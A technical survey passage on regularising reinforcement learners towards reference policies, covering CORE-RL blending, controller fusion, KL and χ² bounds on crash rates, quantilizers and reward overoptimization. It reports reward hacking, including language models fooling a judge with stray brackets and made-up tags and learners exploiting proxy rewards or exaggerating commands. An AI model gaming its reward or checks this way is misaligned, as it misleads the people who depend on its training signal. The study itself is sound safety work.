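Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, average the two commands instead of adding them. Their method, CORE-RL, carries out

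$$u(s) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,u_\theta(s) + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,u_0(s),$$

where u_θ is the learner's command and u₀ is the controller's. At λ = 4, the learner supplies a fifth of the command. If the controller steers straight ahead and the learner steers 10 degrees to the right, the car steers 2 degrees to the right.

Rearranging the formula gives u = u₀ + (u_θ − u₀)/(1 + λ). A blended controller is therefore a residual policy whose correction is a fixed share of the difference between the learner's action and the controller's.

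The blend is also the command that minimises

$$(u-u_\theta)^2 + \lambda\,(u-u_0)^2,$$

as you can check by setting the derivative to zero. This looks like the penalties discussed earlier, but it contains no reward. The car moves a fifth of the way towards the learner's command whether that command would earn slightly more or vastly more. The learner can make up for this by exaggerating. It trains on the results of the blended command, so if steering 10 degrees pays well, it can learn to ask for 50. Only a limit on the learner's own commands rules this out.

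Cheng and colleagues wanted more reliable training. Reinforcement learning often produces a good policy in one run and a useless one in the next, because the starting network and the gradient estimates are random. Multiplying the learner's command by 1/(1 + λ) divides its variance by (1 + λ)², so a weight of 1/5 divides the variance by 25. For a given gradient and learning rate, this result covers the variation in the policy that comes from noisy gradients, but not the variation in reward.

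Lower variance comes at the cost of bias towards the controller. Cheng and colleagues measure this with the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. It runs from 0 to 1. If D is the distance between the controller and the best policy, they state that once training has converged,

$$D_{TV}(\pi_{\mathrm{blend}},\pi_{\mathrm{best}}) \le \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,D.$$

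At λ = 4, the blend would be at most 0.8D from the best policy, where D is the distance between the controller and the best policy. The blend's distance from the best policy is also at least D minus 1/(1 + λ) times the distance between learner and controller, so if the learner stays near a poor controller, the blend cannot be near the best policy.

The proof has a gap because it treats the blend as a policy that follows the learner a fifth of the time and the controller otherwise, whereas CORE-RL takes a weighted average of their commands. Suppose the controller always steers 0 degrees and the best policy always steers 10. They never choose the same action, so the distance between them, D, is 1. If the learner has found the best policy, the blend always steers 2 degrees. That is never the best action either, so the blend's distance from the best policy is also 1, not 0.8. The result does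 hold if distance is measured between commands, since the blend is 8 degrees from the best command and the controller is 10 degrees from it.

### Letting prediction error set the weight

A fixed λ holds back a learner that has become good. CORE-RL can therefore adjust λ at every step, using the critic's prediction error

$$\delta = r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

This is the difference between the value the critic predicted and the reward received plus the value it predicts next. The weight is

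$$\lambda(s_t) = \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-C|\delta_{t-1}|}\right),$$

where engineers choose C and λ_max. The error comes from the previous step because the current one isn't known until the car has acted. With C = 1 and λ_max = 10, an error of 2 gives λ ≈ 8.6, so the learner supplies about 10% of the command. An error of 0.1 gives λ ≈ 0.95, and the learner supplies about half. With no error, the learner has full control.

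This is a sensible way to check whether the learner understands its situation, but it doesn't reliably show whether the learner behaves well. A learner that has practised a way of cheating can predict the reward from it very accurately, so the controller's influence would fade just when people needed it.

### What the stability theorem guarantees

The strongest guarantee for CORE-RL concerns stability, which here means that the system stays within a limited region around a target state, such as an upright pole. The idea is to start from a robust controller, one designed to cope with the worst disturbance of a given size, and to treat the learner as one more disturbance. The theorem states that from anywhere in the region where the controller works, the blended policy brings the system into a smaller region around the target and keeps it there. This holds throughout training, however bad the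 learner is, under three assumptions:

- Engineers have a rough model of the system, and a robust controller designed from a linear version of that model stabilises the real system within some region.
- The error of that linear model, including outside disturbances, stays below a fixed limit.
- The gap between the learner's command and the controller's stays below a fixed limit.

A one-dimensional example shows how these fit together. A car has drifted s metres from the centre of its lane. The controller steers back at a speed of s metres per second, wind pushes the car by up to 0.1 metres per second, and the learner's command differs from the controller's by at most 1 metre per second. The blend lets through only 1/(1 + λ) of that difference, so the car moves back towards the centre whenever

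$$|s| > 0.1 + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

At λ = 4, the car settles within 0.3 metres of the centre. At λ = 9 the limit is 0.2 metres, and with no weight on the controller it is 1.1 metres. No λ can bring it below 0.1, because the controller's weight does nothing about the wind. The general theorem has the same two terms, and dividing them by the controller's robustness gives the size of the region. (With several state variables, the proof strictly keeps the system within an ellipsoid that contains the stated region and can be larger.)

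Unlike a cap on each command, this guarantee covers the states the system reaches. But it only ensures that the system stays near a target, and a car that stays within 0.3 metres of the lane's centre can still hit a stopped lorry. The guarantee is also weaker in the adaptive version, where prediction error can drive λ to zero at any time, so only the limit for λ = 0 always applies.

### Results on a pole, a road and a racetrack

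Cheng and colleagues tested CORE-RL on three problems. The first was balancing a pole on a moving cart, with a prior controller designed from a model whose masses and lengths were wrong by about 60%. The second used GPS recordings of cars following one another along eight miles of public road. The learner controlled the acceleration of the fourth car in a chain of five, and had to save fuel without getting too close to the cars in front and behind. The prior controller kept a large distance from both, and braked and accelerated inefficiently. The third was a racing simulator, with a simple prior controller that could get round the track, but only slowly.

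On all three tasks, blending with a suitable λ beat both the controller and the unaided learner on average. Intermediate weights did best, around λ = 4 for the pole and λ = 5 for car-following. A small λ gave the learner too much freedom for the available data, and its rewards were low and varied widely between runs. Runs with a large λ were consistent but stayed close to the controller's performance. The adaptive weight did well throughout and gave the best lap times. The racing result holds only for DDPG, because unaided learners trained with two other algorithms never completed a lap.

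On the pole task, the largest deviation from upright also shrank as λ rose, as the theorem predicts.

Cheng and colleagues compared a blend with a penalty by putting the same squared-distance term into the learner's loss instead of averaging the commands. The penalty gave lower rewards, and runs still varied widely. A likely reason is that a blended controller affects every command from the first step, whereas a loss term acts only through gradual updates. However, they tested the penalty on only one simple task, and it was not a KL penalty on a stochastic policy.

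### Comparisons between methods

*Bayesian Controller Fusion* describes a blend whose weights depend on uncertainty. The learner and the controller each produce a normal distribution over commands, and the method multiplies the two together. The resulting average command is

$$\mu = \frac{\sigma_0^2\,\mu_\theta + \sigma_\theta^2\,\mu_0}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_\theta^2},$$

where μ_θ and σ_θ are the learner's mean and standard deviation, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the controller's. This is the CORE-RL formula with λ = σ_θ²/σ₀². If the learner's standard deviation is twice the controller's, λ is 4. The researchers estimated the learner's uncertainty by training ten networks and measuring how much they disagreed, which they found steadier than prediction error.

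They compared the method with four others on two simulated tasks. In one, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. In the other, an arm had to reach a point while staying in positions from which it could easily move in any direction. The table shows the largest improvement over the controller.

| Method | Navigation | Reaching |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion weighted by uncertainty | 116% | 282% |
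| Planned switch from controller to learner | 109% | 229% |
| Residual policy | 95% | 110% |
| CORE-RL with adaptive weight | 42% | Failed to learn |
| KL penalty with automatic weight | 21% | Failed to learn |

The researchers suggest that the residual policy fell behind on reaching because the controller was so far from the best solution that a correction couldn't easily express the change. The KL penalty and CORE-RL kept the robot close to the controller's path, which prevented it from finding better ones. The researchers were testing their own method, and other settings might have helped the other methods. Still, the ranking fits the trade-off in the CORE-RL experiments, where a heavy weight on the controller limited improvement.

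In a separate navigation test with a fixed start and goal, fusion finished training without any collisions. The other four methods each had several, though the KL penalty and CORE-RL had fewer than the other two. Fusion needed a cautious controller to avoid collisions. A simpler one that drove straight at the goal also sped up learning but was prone to hitting obstacles.

The researchers also tested what happens when the controller is switched off after training.

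| Test after training | Controller alone | Learner alone | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated navigation, familiar arenas (efficiency score, maximum 1) | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Simulated navigation, new arena | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Real robot, time on two routes | 274 s and 277 s | Collided on both | 135 s and 117 s |
| Real arm, goals reached | 98.2% | 78.6% | 98.2% |

In the training arenas, the learner did just as well without the controller. In new surroundings without it, the learner reversed erratically and crashed. The learner and controller had been cautious together, but the learner had not become cautious on its own, despite training alongside the controller throughout. Testing only in the training arenas would have shown no reason to keep the controller.

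Fusion protects the robot where the learner is uncertain, usually in situations where it has little experience. In situations it has encountered thousands of times, the learner is confident even if its actions are bad. If the learner's standard deviation is 0.1 and the controller's is 0.5, the controller supplies only about 4% of the command. Engineers largely choose the controller's standard deviation. In the navigation task, values between 0.5 and 1 worked best, while much lower or higher values prevented the robot from learning. Averaging can also be dangerous when the learner and controller are both confident but would pass an obstacle on different sides.

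Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, used the existing policy's uncertainty instead. They applied a learned correction to policies that imitate human demonstrations, but only where the imitation policy's uncertainty was above a threshold. They compared this with fine-tuning the imitation policy directly, with an earlier capped residual method, and with a method that picks whichever of two proposed actions has the higher critic value. Their method did best in five of six simulated manipulation comparisons and roughly tied with fine-tuning in the sixth.

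Without the threshold, residual learning was less stable. On a task with camera images, its success rate fell to 0% at the start of training before recovering, whereas fine-tuning improved slowly and steadily. But a constant threshold kept the learner at about the level of the imitation policy. The best results came from lowering the threshold to zero, much as kickstarting removes the teacher, so that the correction applied everywhere by the end.

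The method also assumes that the imitation policy is right when it is confident. Dodeja and colleagues found that this assumption failed when the demonstrations included aimless play. When uncertainty was measured as distance from the training data, the learner could not improve on the imitation policy. Measuring uncertainty as disagreement among several imitation policies worked better.

### Choosing between these methods and distillation

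None of these comparisons included a distilled student, so the evidence on distillation is indirect. In the closest test, Cheng and colleagues trained a learner to imitate the controller before starting reinforcement learning. It earned less reward than CORE-RL and varied more between runs. But it imitated the controller only once, at the start, and a student that kept imitating during training might have done better.

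A distilled student runs without its teacher, which matters if the teacher is slow or needs a lot of computation. Distillation also works for actions that cannot be averaged. Residual and blended policies need the controller at every step. Jeon and colleagues had to solve a planning problem 100 times a second on the robot, and training took three to four hours instead of half an hour.

In return, engineers can still inspect and adjust the controller after training. Jeon and colleagues raised how high it lifted the robot's feet from 7.5 to 15 centimetres, and the simulated robot climbed steps that had been tripping it, without retraining. Changing a distilled student in this way would normally require retraining.

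The methods also limit different things. If the reference controller gives exactly one command in each state, even a tiny correction makes the KL divergence infinite. Conversely, a small divergence can allow large departures. If a reference driver swerves as hard as the car allows in 0.1% of decisions and the learner does so in 1%, the divergence is only 0.014 nats per decision. A cap on corrections therefore suits systems where only large departures are dangerous, while a limit on divergence suits systems where the danger comes from doing unusual things often.

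| Method | What it needs from the prior | Can the learner surpass the prior? | Does the prior remain after training? | What is bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Action probabilities, above zero for any action the learner may need | Yes, where the extra reward outweighs the penalty | Only through what the network has learned | At the optimum, divergence is at most the reward gained divided by β |
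| Distillation | Action probabilities or example actions | Usually only with added reward and a falling weight on the teacher | Only through what the student has learned | Nothing, though the loss pulls the student towards the teacher |
| Shaping with a teacher's values | A value estimate for each state | Yes, since the best policy is unchanged | No | Nothing |
| Residual policy | A command in every state, during training and use | Yes, within any cap | Yes, though an uncapped correction can cancel it | The size of each correction, if there is a cap |
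| Blended controller | A command in every state, and a robust controller for the stability theorem | Yes, within the limits set by the weight | Yes, unless its weight falls to zero | The share of the disagreement that reaches the command, and distance from a target state if the theorem's assumptions hold |

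## The safety argument and what a bound on divergence guarantees

Few of the methods described so far come with a proof of safety. People who anchor a learner mostly rely on an informal argument: the reference policy behaves acceptably, training keeps the learner near it, and so the learner will behave acceptably too. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, explain the appeal of a KL constraint in these terms, since an outcome that is very unlikely under the reference should stay very unlikely under the learner. Written out, the argument has four premises:

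1. Training keeps the learner near the reference over whole episodes.
2. Nearness keeps bad outcomes rare.
3. Proxy reward (the reward that training uses) gained near the reference is also true reward (what the designers care about).
4. The reference is itself safe in the situations the learner reaches.

Keeping an agent close to a reference policy doesn't make a flawed reward accurate. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that regularisation alone can't guarantee a reduction in wrong answers that pass an automatic check while preserving correct answers. A reference learned from human behaviour may also be unreliable in situations those humans never encountered. These problems depend on the particular reward and reference, but whether training keeps the agent close to the reference, and how much protection that gives, are largely mathematical questions with fairly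 exact answers.

Suppose the reference is a driving policy that has a serious crash on one trip in a million.

### From single steps to whole episodes

The probability of a whole episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the world's responses. The learner and the reference drive in the same world, so the world's part cancels when you divide one episode probability by the other. Taking the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum, and averaging over the learner's episodes gives

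$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{episode}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\Vert\,\pi_0(\cdot|s_t)\big)\right].$$

The divergence is averaged over the states that the learner visits, so an engineer who compares the two policies only on the reference's trips could miss a large divergence on roads that only the learner takes.

A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about the total.

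A low average divergence per token can also hide a few large changes. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared a 32-billion-parameter model's token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning. More than 83% of token positions had hardly changed under one training method, and more than 98% under another. Yet the few changed positions accounted for the improvement in mathematics. Replacing a small share of the trained model's tokens with the original model's choices lowered accuracy to about its original level. The method with the 83% figure used no KL penalty, so agreement on most tokens is weak evidence that a penalty has an effect.

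### Averages over inputs, and penalties that reward outweighs

Training code usually controls the average divergence over many inputs. If a model's average is 0.1 nats per answer, it might diverge by 0.1 nats on every prompt, or by 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and not at all on the others. In the second case, people who mostly send those unusual prompts would be using a very different model from the reference. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, similarly cautions that its analysis doesn't establish that preserved behaviour carries over to a different mix of prompts.

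Cohen and colleagues' formal definition avoids this problem by taking the largest divergence over everything the agent might observe. This is much stricter than an average and much harder to check by sampling.

A penalty of β per nat doesn't fix the total divergence in advance. The learner could always copy the reference and incur no penalty, so the best policy must gain at least β in reward over the reference for each nat of divergence. If total reward lies between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the divergence can still reach 10 nats. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) derives a similar limit for a method that steers a language model while it writes. That limit is the largest possible reward times a factor that grows as the penalties weaken.

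Long episodes make this worse, because the learner may be penalised only once for switching to a new strategy and then collect reward at every later step. Suppose the reference would start a manoeuvre on one trip in a million but, once started, would continue it. Always making the switch adds ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats of divergence, which is a penalty of 1.38 in reward at β = 0.1. If the manoeuvre earns an extra 0.01 per step, it earns 10 over 1,000 steps, about seven times the penalty.

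When Cohen and colleagues trained a language model, the fixed penalty on divergence was "swamped" once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They instead designed a network whose divergence can't exceed a KL budget, and gave it 10 or 20 nats per episode. Such a budget keeps the learner within a known distance of the reference whatever the reward, but it doesn't establish how safe the learner is within that distance.

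### How rare a bad outcome stays

Let p be the reference's chance of a serious crash on a trip, and q the learner's. If you sort all possible trips into those with a crash and those without, the KL divergence over the whole trip splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{episode}} = \left[q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right] + q\,\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{crash}} + (1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{no\ crash}}.$$

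The bracketed term is the divergence between the two policies' crash probabilities. The other terms measure how the policies differ among trips that crash and among trips that don't. These terms can't be negative, so the bracketed term can't exceed the total divergence. ThinkSafe uses the same split, and *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the bound from the data-processing inequality, a general rule that ignoring details can't increase a KL divergence.

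Solving for q gives the highest crash rate that each total allows.

| Reference's crash rate | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trip in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| One trip in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| One trip in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |

A divergence bound of 0.1 nats per trip, which most engineers would consider very close, allows the crash rate to rise from one in a million to more than one in a hundred. A bound of 20 nats allows a crash on every trip if the reference crashes at least about once in 485 million trips.

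Making the reference safer helps surprisingly little. With KL divergence capped at 0.1 nats, a reference that crashes a thousand times less often lowers the learner's maximum crash rate only from 1.2% to 0.7%, because the divergence needed to make an outcome common grows with the logarithm of how rare it was under the reference. But if the reference never crashes, a learner with any finite KL divergence from it never crashes either.

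A learner can reach these worst-case figures. If the reward is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference's proportions within each group, so the two extra terms are zero. If the reward is unrelated to crashes, the best policy leaves the crash rate at one in a million. The learner comes closer to the worst case when the reward favours crashes or something that tends to cause them, such as speed.

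The inequality applies to good outcomes as well, which makes a budget hard to choose. *Mining or Synthesis?* uses it to calculate the least divergence a model needs to solve a problem it rarely gets right. For example, a task might take 20 decisions, each of which the reference gets right half the time. A learner that always gets all 20 right diverges by 20 × ln 2 ≈ 13.9 nats, slightly more than it takes to make a one-in-a-million crash certain. A budget on total divergence that allows this improvement therefore can't rule out the crash by itself.

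Some safety papers use a simpler bound, Pinsker's inequality, under which q − p is at most √(KL/2). *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses it to bound how often a fine-tuned language model produces harmful text. Pinsker's inequality is much weaker for rare outcomes. At 0.1 nats it limits the crash rate only to about 22%, and at 2 nats or more it gives no limit.

### Other ways to measure divergence

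The protection depends on which divergence the engineers limit. The table again uses a reference that crashes on one trip in a million, with every divergence measured over whole trips. The divergences have different units, so a limit of 1 is stricter for some than for others.

| Measure | Limit | Highest crash rate allowed | Value if every trip crashes | Highest rate if the reference never crashes |
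|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π0) | 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 13.8 nats | 0 |
| KL(π0‖π) | 0.1 nats | 9.5% | Infinite | 9.5% |
| χ² divergence | 1 | 0.1% | About 1 million | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 10% | Almost 1 | 10% |
| Largest probability ratio | 10 | 0.001% | 1 million | 0 |

KL(π0‖π) is a poor choice for keeping rare disasters rare, because it averages over the reference's trips and almost none of those crash. This is the direction that the K3 estimator penalises when it is used in the loss.

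The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average over the learner's behaviour of π/π0, minus 1. For a single event it gives

$$\frac{(q-p)^2}{p(1-p)} \le \chi^2(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0).$$

With p at one in a million, a χ² of 1 limits q to about 0.1%. This is stricter than the comparable KL limit. A χ² of 1 implies a KL divergence of at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, but a KL limit of 0.69 nats would by itself allow a crash rate of 6.8%. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prefer χ² because its penalty rises exponentially with the log ratio of the two probabilities, whereas KL's rises only linearly. However, χ² penalises rare, useful behaviour just as severely. Getting all 20 decisions right in the earlier task would give a χ² of about a million.

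Total variation gives no extra protection against rare outcomes, because moving a percentage point of probability away from the reference adds the same amount to the distance however rare the outcome it moves to. Cohen and colleagues prove that when a learner maximises reward under a limit on total variation, it raises the probability only of actions with the highest possible value. This holds even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

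In the three-action example (A 90%, B 9.9% and C 0.1%, with rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1), the best policy under a total variation limit of 0.1 moves ten percentage points from A to C and leaves B at 9.9%. A KL penalty discourages moving probability to C more than to B, so some of the probability goes to B, the more ordinary improvement. This difference matters a lot if C is a way of cheating.

### Quantilizers and caps on the probability ratio

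Capping the probability ratio gives the simplest guarantee. If no trip is more than ten times as probable under the learner as under the reference, the same limit applies to any set of trips, including all those that end in a crash. So if the reference crashes on fewer than one trip in a million, the learner crashes on fewer than one in 100,000.

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces the *quantilizer*, an agent that Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, designed around this idea. A quantilizer ranks the reference's actions by expected reward and picks one at random from the top share, in proportion to the reference's probabilities. In the three-action example, C and B together make up exactly the top 10%, so a 0.1-quantilizer takes C 1% of the time, B 99% and A never. Its KL divergence from the reference is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. If the only constraint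 were a KL limit of 2.3 nats, the best policy would take C about 42% of the time.

The 0.1-quantilizer makes no action more than ten times as likely as the reference does, so for any cost that is never negative, its expected cost is at most ten times the reference's. This bound holds even if the designers don't know what the cost is. Taylor also proved that, among policies with this guarantee, the quantilizer earns the most reward. But the guarantee is reassuring only if the reference's own expected cost is very low.

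The condition that costs can't be negative also matters. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides true reward into the part the designers wrote down and an unknown remainder. The guarantee holds if the remainder can only lower the score, or can raise it by no more than a known amount. If it can raise the score without limit, large hidden benefits in ordinary behaviour can offset large hidden harms in the top 10% when the reference's average is taken. For example, if the remainder is −100 on the top 10% and about +11 on everything else, the reference averages about zero, but the quantilizer gets −100 every time.

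Carey tested approximate quantilizers, which imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. They did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on all three. They substantially outperformed imitation of all the demonstrations only on a hopping-robot task, when they imitated just the top 1%, and did somewhat worse than it on a hill-climbing car and a pinball game. The pinball result is a little discouraging because, of the three tasks, the theory offered a guarantee only for that one. But it doesn't contradict the theorem, since the networks only approximated true quantilizers.

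The cap must also apply to whole episodes. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses separately at each of six steps can make a sequence of actions a million times more likely, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. But a cap of ten on whole episodes severely limits how much the learner can improve. In the task with 20 decisions, the reference gets everything right about once in a million attempts, so the capped learner could do so at most about once in 100,000.

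Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, choose the cap from data. They start with a safe policy, a more ambitious new policy and a tolerance, such as 5% of actions breaking a rule. They weight each recorded violation by how much more probable the new policy makes that action, and look for the loosest cap at which the estimated risk, plus a margin for limited data, stays within the tolerance. The agent then randomly discards some of the new policy's proposed actions to stay within the cap.

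This lets engineers state the risk they accept instead of guessing how many nats correspond to it. In experiments on designing biological molecules, moderate caps sometimes improved the results by avoiding designs that couldn't be made. The guarantee holds for a finite amount of data and covers measurable average losses in an environment that doesn't change. A crash that happens once in a million trips will probably not appear in a few thousand recorded ones, so the method suits a tolerance of 5% much better than a tolerance of one in a million.

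### Similar actions can lead to different states

The limits above apply to divergence over a whole episode. Many training methods instead penalise the average difference between the two policies' actions at each step. Small differences can add up over many steps, as with the cart that drifts when its correction is capped.

Suppose a robot moves sideways once a second. Under the reference policy, each move is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The learner's moves have the same spread but average 1 centimetre to the right. The divergence is only 0.005 nats per step, so you would have to watch many moves to tell the policies apart. But after 1,000 steps, the learner is on average 10 metres to the right. If everything more than 8 metres to the right is a ditch, the reference ends up in it 0.6% of the time and the learner 74% of the time.

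The total divergence over the episode is 5 nats, so a KL budget below 5 nats for the whole episode would rule out the drift, although a target for the average divergence per step could easily allow it.

Another option is to compare *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state and action pair, usually with later steps counting for less. In Laidlaw and colleagues' example of a simulated insulin pump, a policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference looks similar to it at each dose, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The two occupancy measures differ greatly because the state includes the glucose level. In the researchers' experiments, penalising differences in occupancy generally worked better than penalising differences in actions.

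They also prove that almost any penalty on average action divergence can fail. Their counterexample has a good state and a bad state, and the agent can never leave the bad one. The discount factor is 0.999. At each step in the good state, the reference has a 0.1% chance of moving to the bad state, and the learner has a 0.2% chance. The divergence is only about 0.0004 nats per step, but the reference spends half its discounted time in each state, while the learner spends about twice as long in the bad state as in the good one. If the proxy reward favours the bad state, the learner's gain in proxy reward outweighs the penalty, even though its true reward falls below the reference's.

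Occupancy measures record shares of time, so they give little weight to a brief disaster. Clipping a cyclist might take one step of a 1,000-step trip. If nothing else changes, raising the collision rate from one in a million trips to one on every trip adds only about 0.013 nats to the KL divergence between occupancy measures. The χ² divergence would rise to about 1,000, but even a χ² limit of 1 would allow a collision on about 3% of trips. A limit on the probability of whole episodes is a better safeguard against brief, irreversible harm.

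When a language model only writes text, exactly one sequence of tokens leads to each state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two policies' occupancy measures then equals the sum of the KL divergences between their action distributions at each token, with the same discounting. This equality generally fails when the model uses tools or talks with people, because their responses are partly random and different actions can lead to the same state.

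## Whether a penalty prevents reward hacking

The safety argument for anchoring depends on proxy reward gained near the reference policy also being true reward. This is plausible because designers usually choose a proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is short journey times for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. When all the cars drive much as people do, higher speeds go with shorter journey times. But a learner trained on the proxy alone used its cars to block the slip roads, which sped up traffic on the motorway and left the cars behind the blockage stuck.

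Human drivers rarely stop on a slip road and stay there, so a penalty for deviating from a human reference policy would discourage an agent from doing so. How well such penalties work in general depends on how the proxy reward differs from the true reward.

### True reward rises and then falls

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Finally, they trained language models to maximise the proxies' scores, mostly without a KL penalty, and tracked both the proxy and true rewards.

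Proxy reward kept rising as the learner moved away from its starting point. True reward rose, peaked and then fell. With d as the square root of KL(π‖π0), and true reward measured from the reference's level, the curve for reinforcement learning was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where a and b depend on the proxy. The peak is at log d = a/b − 1, and the curve returns to zero at log d = a/b. The KL divergence there is e² ≈ 7.4 times its value at the peak. If true reward peaked at 10 nats and the formula continued to hold, the learner would be worse than the reference beyond about 74 nats.

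Proxies gave better results when they were larger or trained on more comparisons, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger learner's true reward peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller learner's, so the larger learner did not exploit the proxy more.

These results don't give a safe number of nats that engineers could use elsewhere. Gao and colleagues also tried the simpler method of generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest. It produced the same gain, and the same damage, with far less divergence than reinforcement learning. Even picking the best of 60,000 answers diverges by only about 10 nats. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the amount of preference data and the divergence budget as separate limits, and notes that earlier researchers usually took the proxy as given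 without asking how much divergence its training data could support.

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a language model directly on preferred and rejected answers. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

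### What a penalty adds to stopping early

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty. The penalty did not change the true reward at a given divergence. It made the learner settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the run early would have. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two rewards. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

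The penalty did better in more recent experiments. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained three sizes of language model on learned reward models and used a separate model to compare the results with reference answers. They stopped every run early, based on its win rate on the training prompts. The penalty still raised the win rate from 12.8% to 16.9% for the smallest model, from 21.7% to 27.6% for the middle one and from 44.2% to 52.8% for the largest, which suggests that it does more than early stopping.

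Another test used two kinds of reward to train models on school mathematics. One came from a program that checked the answer and its format. The other came from a small language model acting as judge. The judge was given the correct answer, but the models being trained could still fool it with stray brackets and made-up tags.

| Accuracy on school mathematics | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
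|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5-billion-parameter model, checking program | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model, checking program | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.5-billion-parameter model, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The penalty was useless or harmful when the reward was accurate. With the judge, it turned a collapse into a large improvement for the bigger model. (Stopping early might have saved some of that accuracy too, since true accuracy peaked early in the unpenalised runs.)

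### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when a KL penalty can be expected to help. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Whether the penalty helps depends on how often the reference policy produces behaviour with an extreme error.

Suppose first that V and X are independent under the reference and both are light-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. A normal distribution is an example. The best policy under a penalty multiplies the reference's probabilities by

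$$e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta},$$

so it favours high true reward and high error separately. Selecting for one does not reduce the other. If both are normal and the error's standard deviation is twice that of true reward, then a fifth of every gain in proxy reward is a true gain. Weakening the penalty always helps in this case, and Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that V itself has no upper limit.

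Large gains in proxy reward also require a large KL divergence from the reference policy. When proxy reward is normally distributed, raising its average by m standard deviations takes m²/2 nats, so 10 nats allows a gain of about 4.5 standard deviations. This matches the square-root growth in proxy reward that Gao and colleagues saw.

A heavy-tailed error is one whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that some bizarre output has a proxy reward of 1,000,000 because of a glitch, and that the reference produces it with probability 10⁻¹². It contributes a millionth of a point to the reference's expected reward, and no ordinary test would ever turn it up. Now let the learner produce it once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise behave exactly like the reference. Expected reward rises by 1,000, and the divergence is

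$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} + 0.999\,\ln 0.999 \approx 0.0207 - 0.0010 \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}.$$

If other outputs have rewards near zero, the best policy under a penalty produces the glitch at least this often unless β is above about 48,000. With a β that large, ordinary differences in quality would have practically no effect on the policy, so the learner would learn nothing useful.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit while earning no more true reward than the reference. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" is slightly too strong, since the learner in the example still behaves like the reference 999 times in 1,000. Its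 training has achieved nothing, but whether it has done harm depends on what the glitch does.

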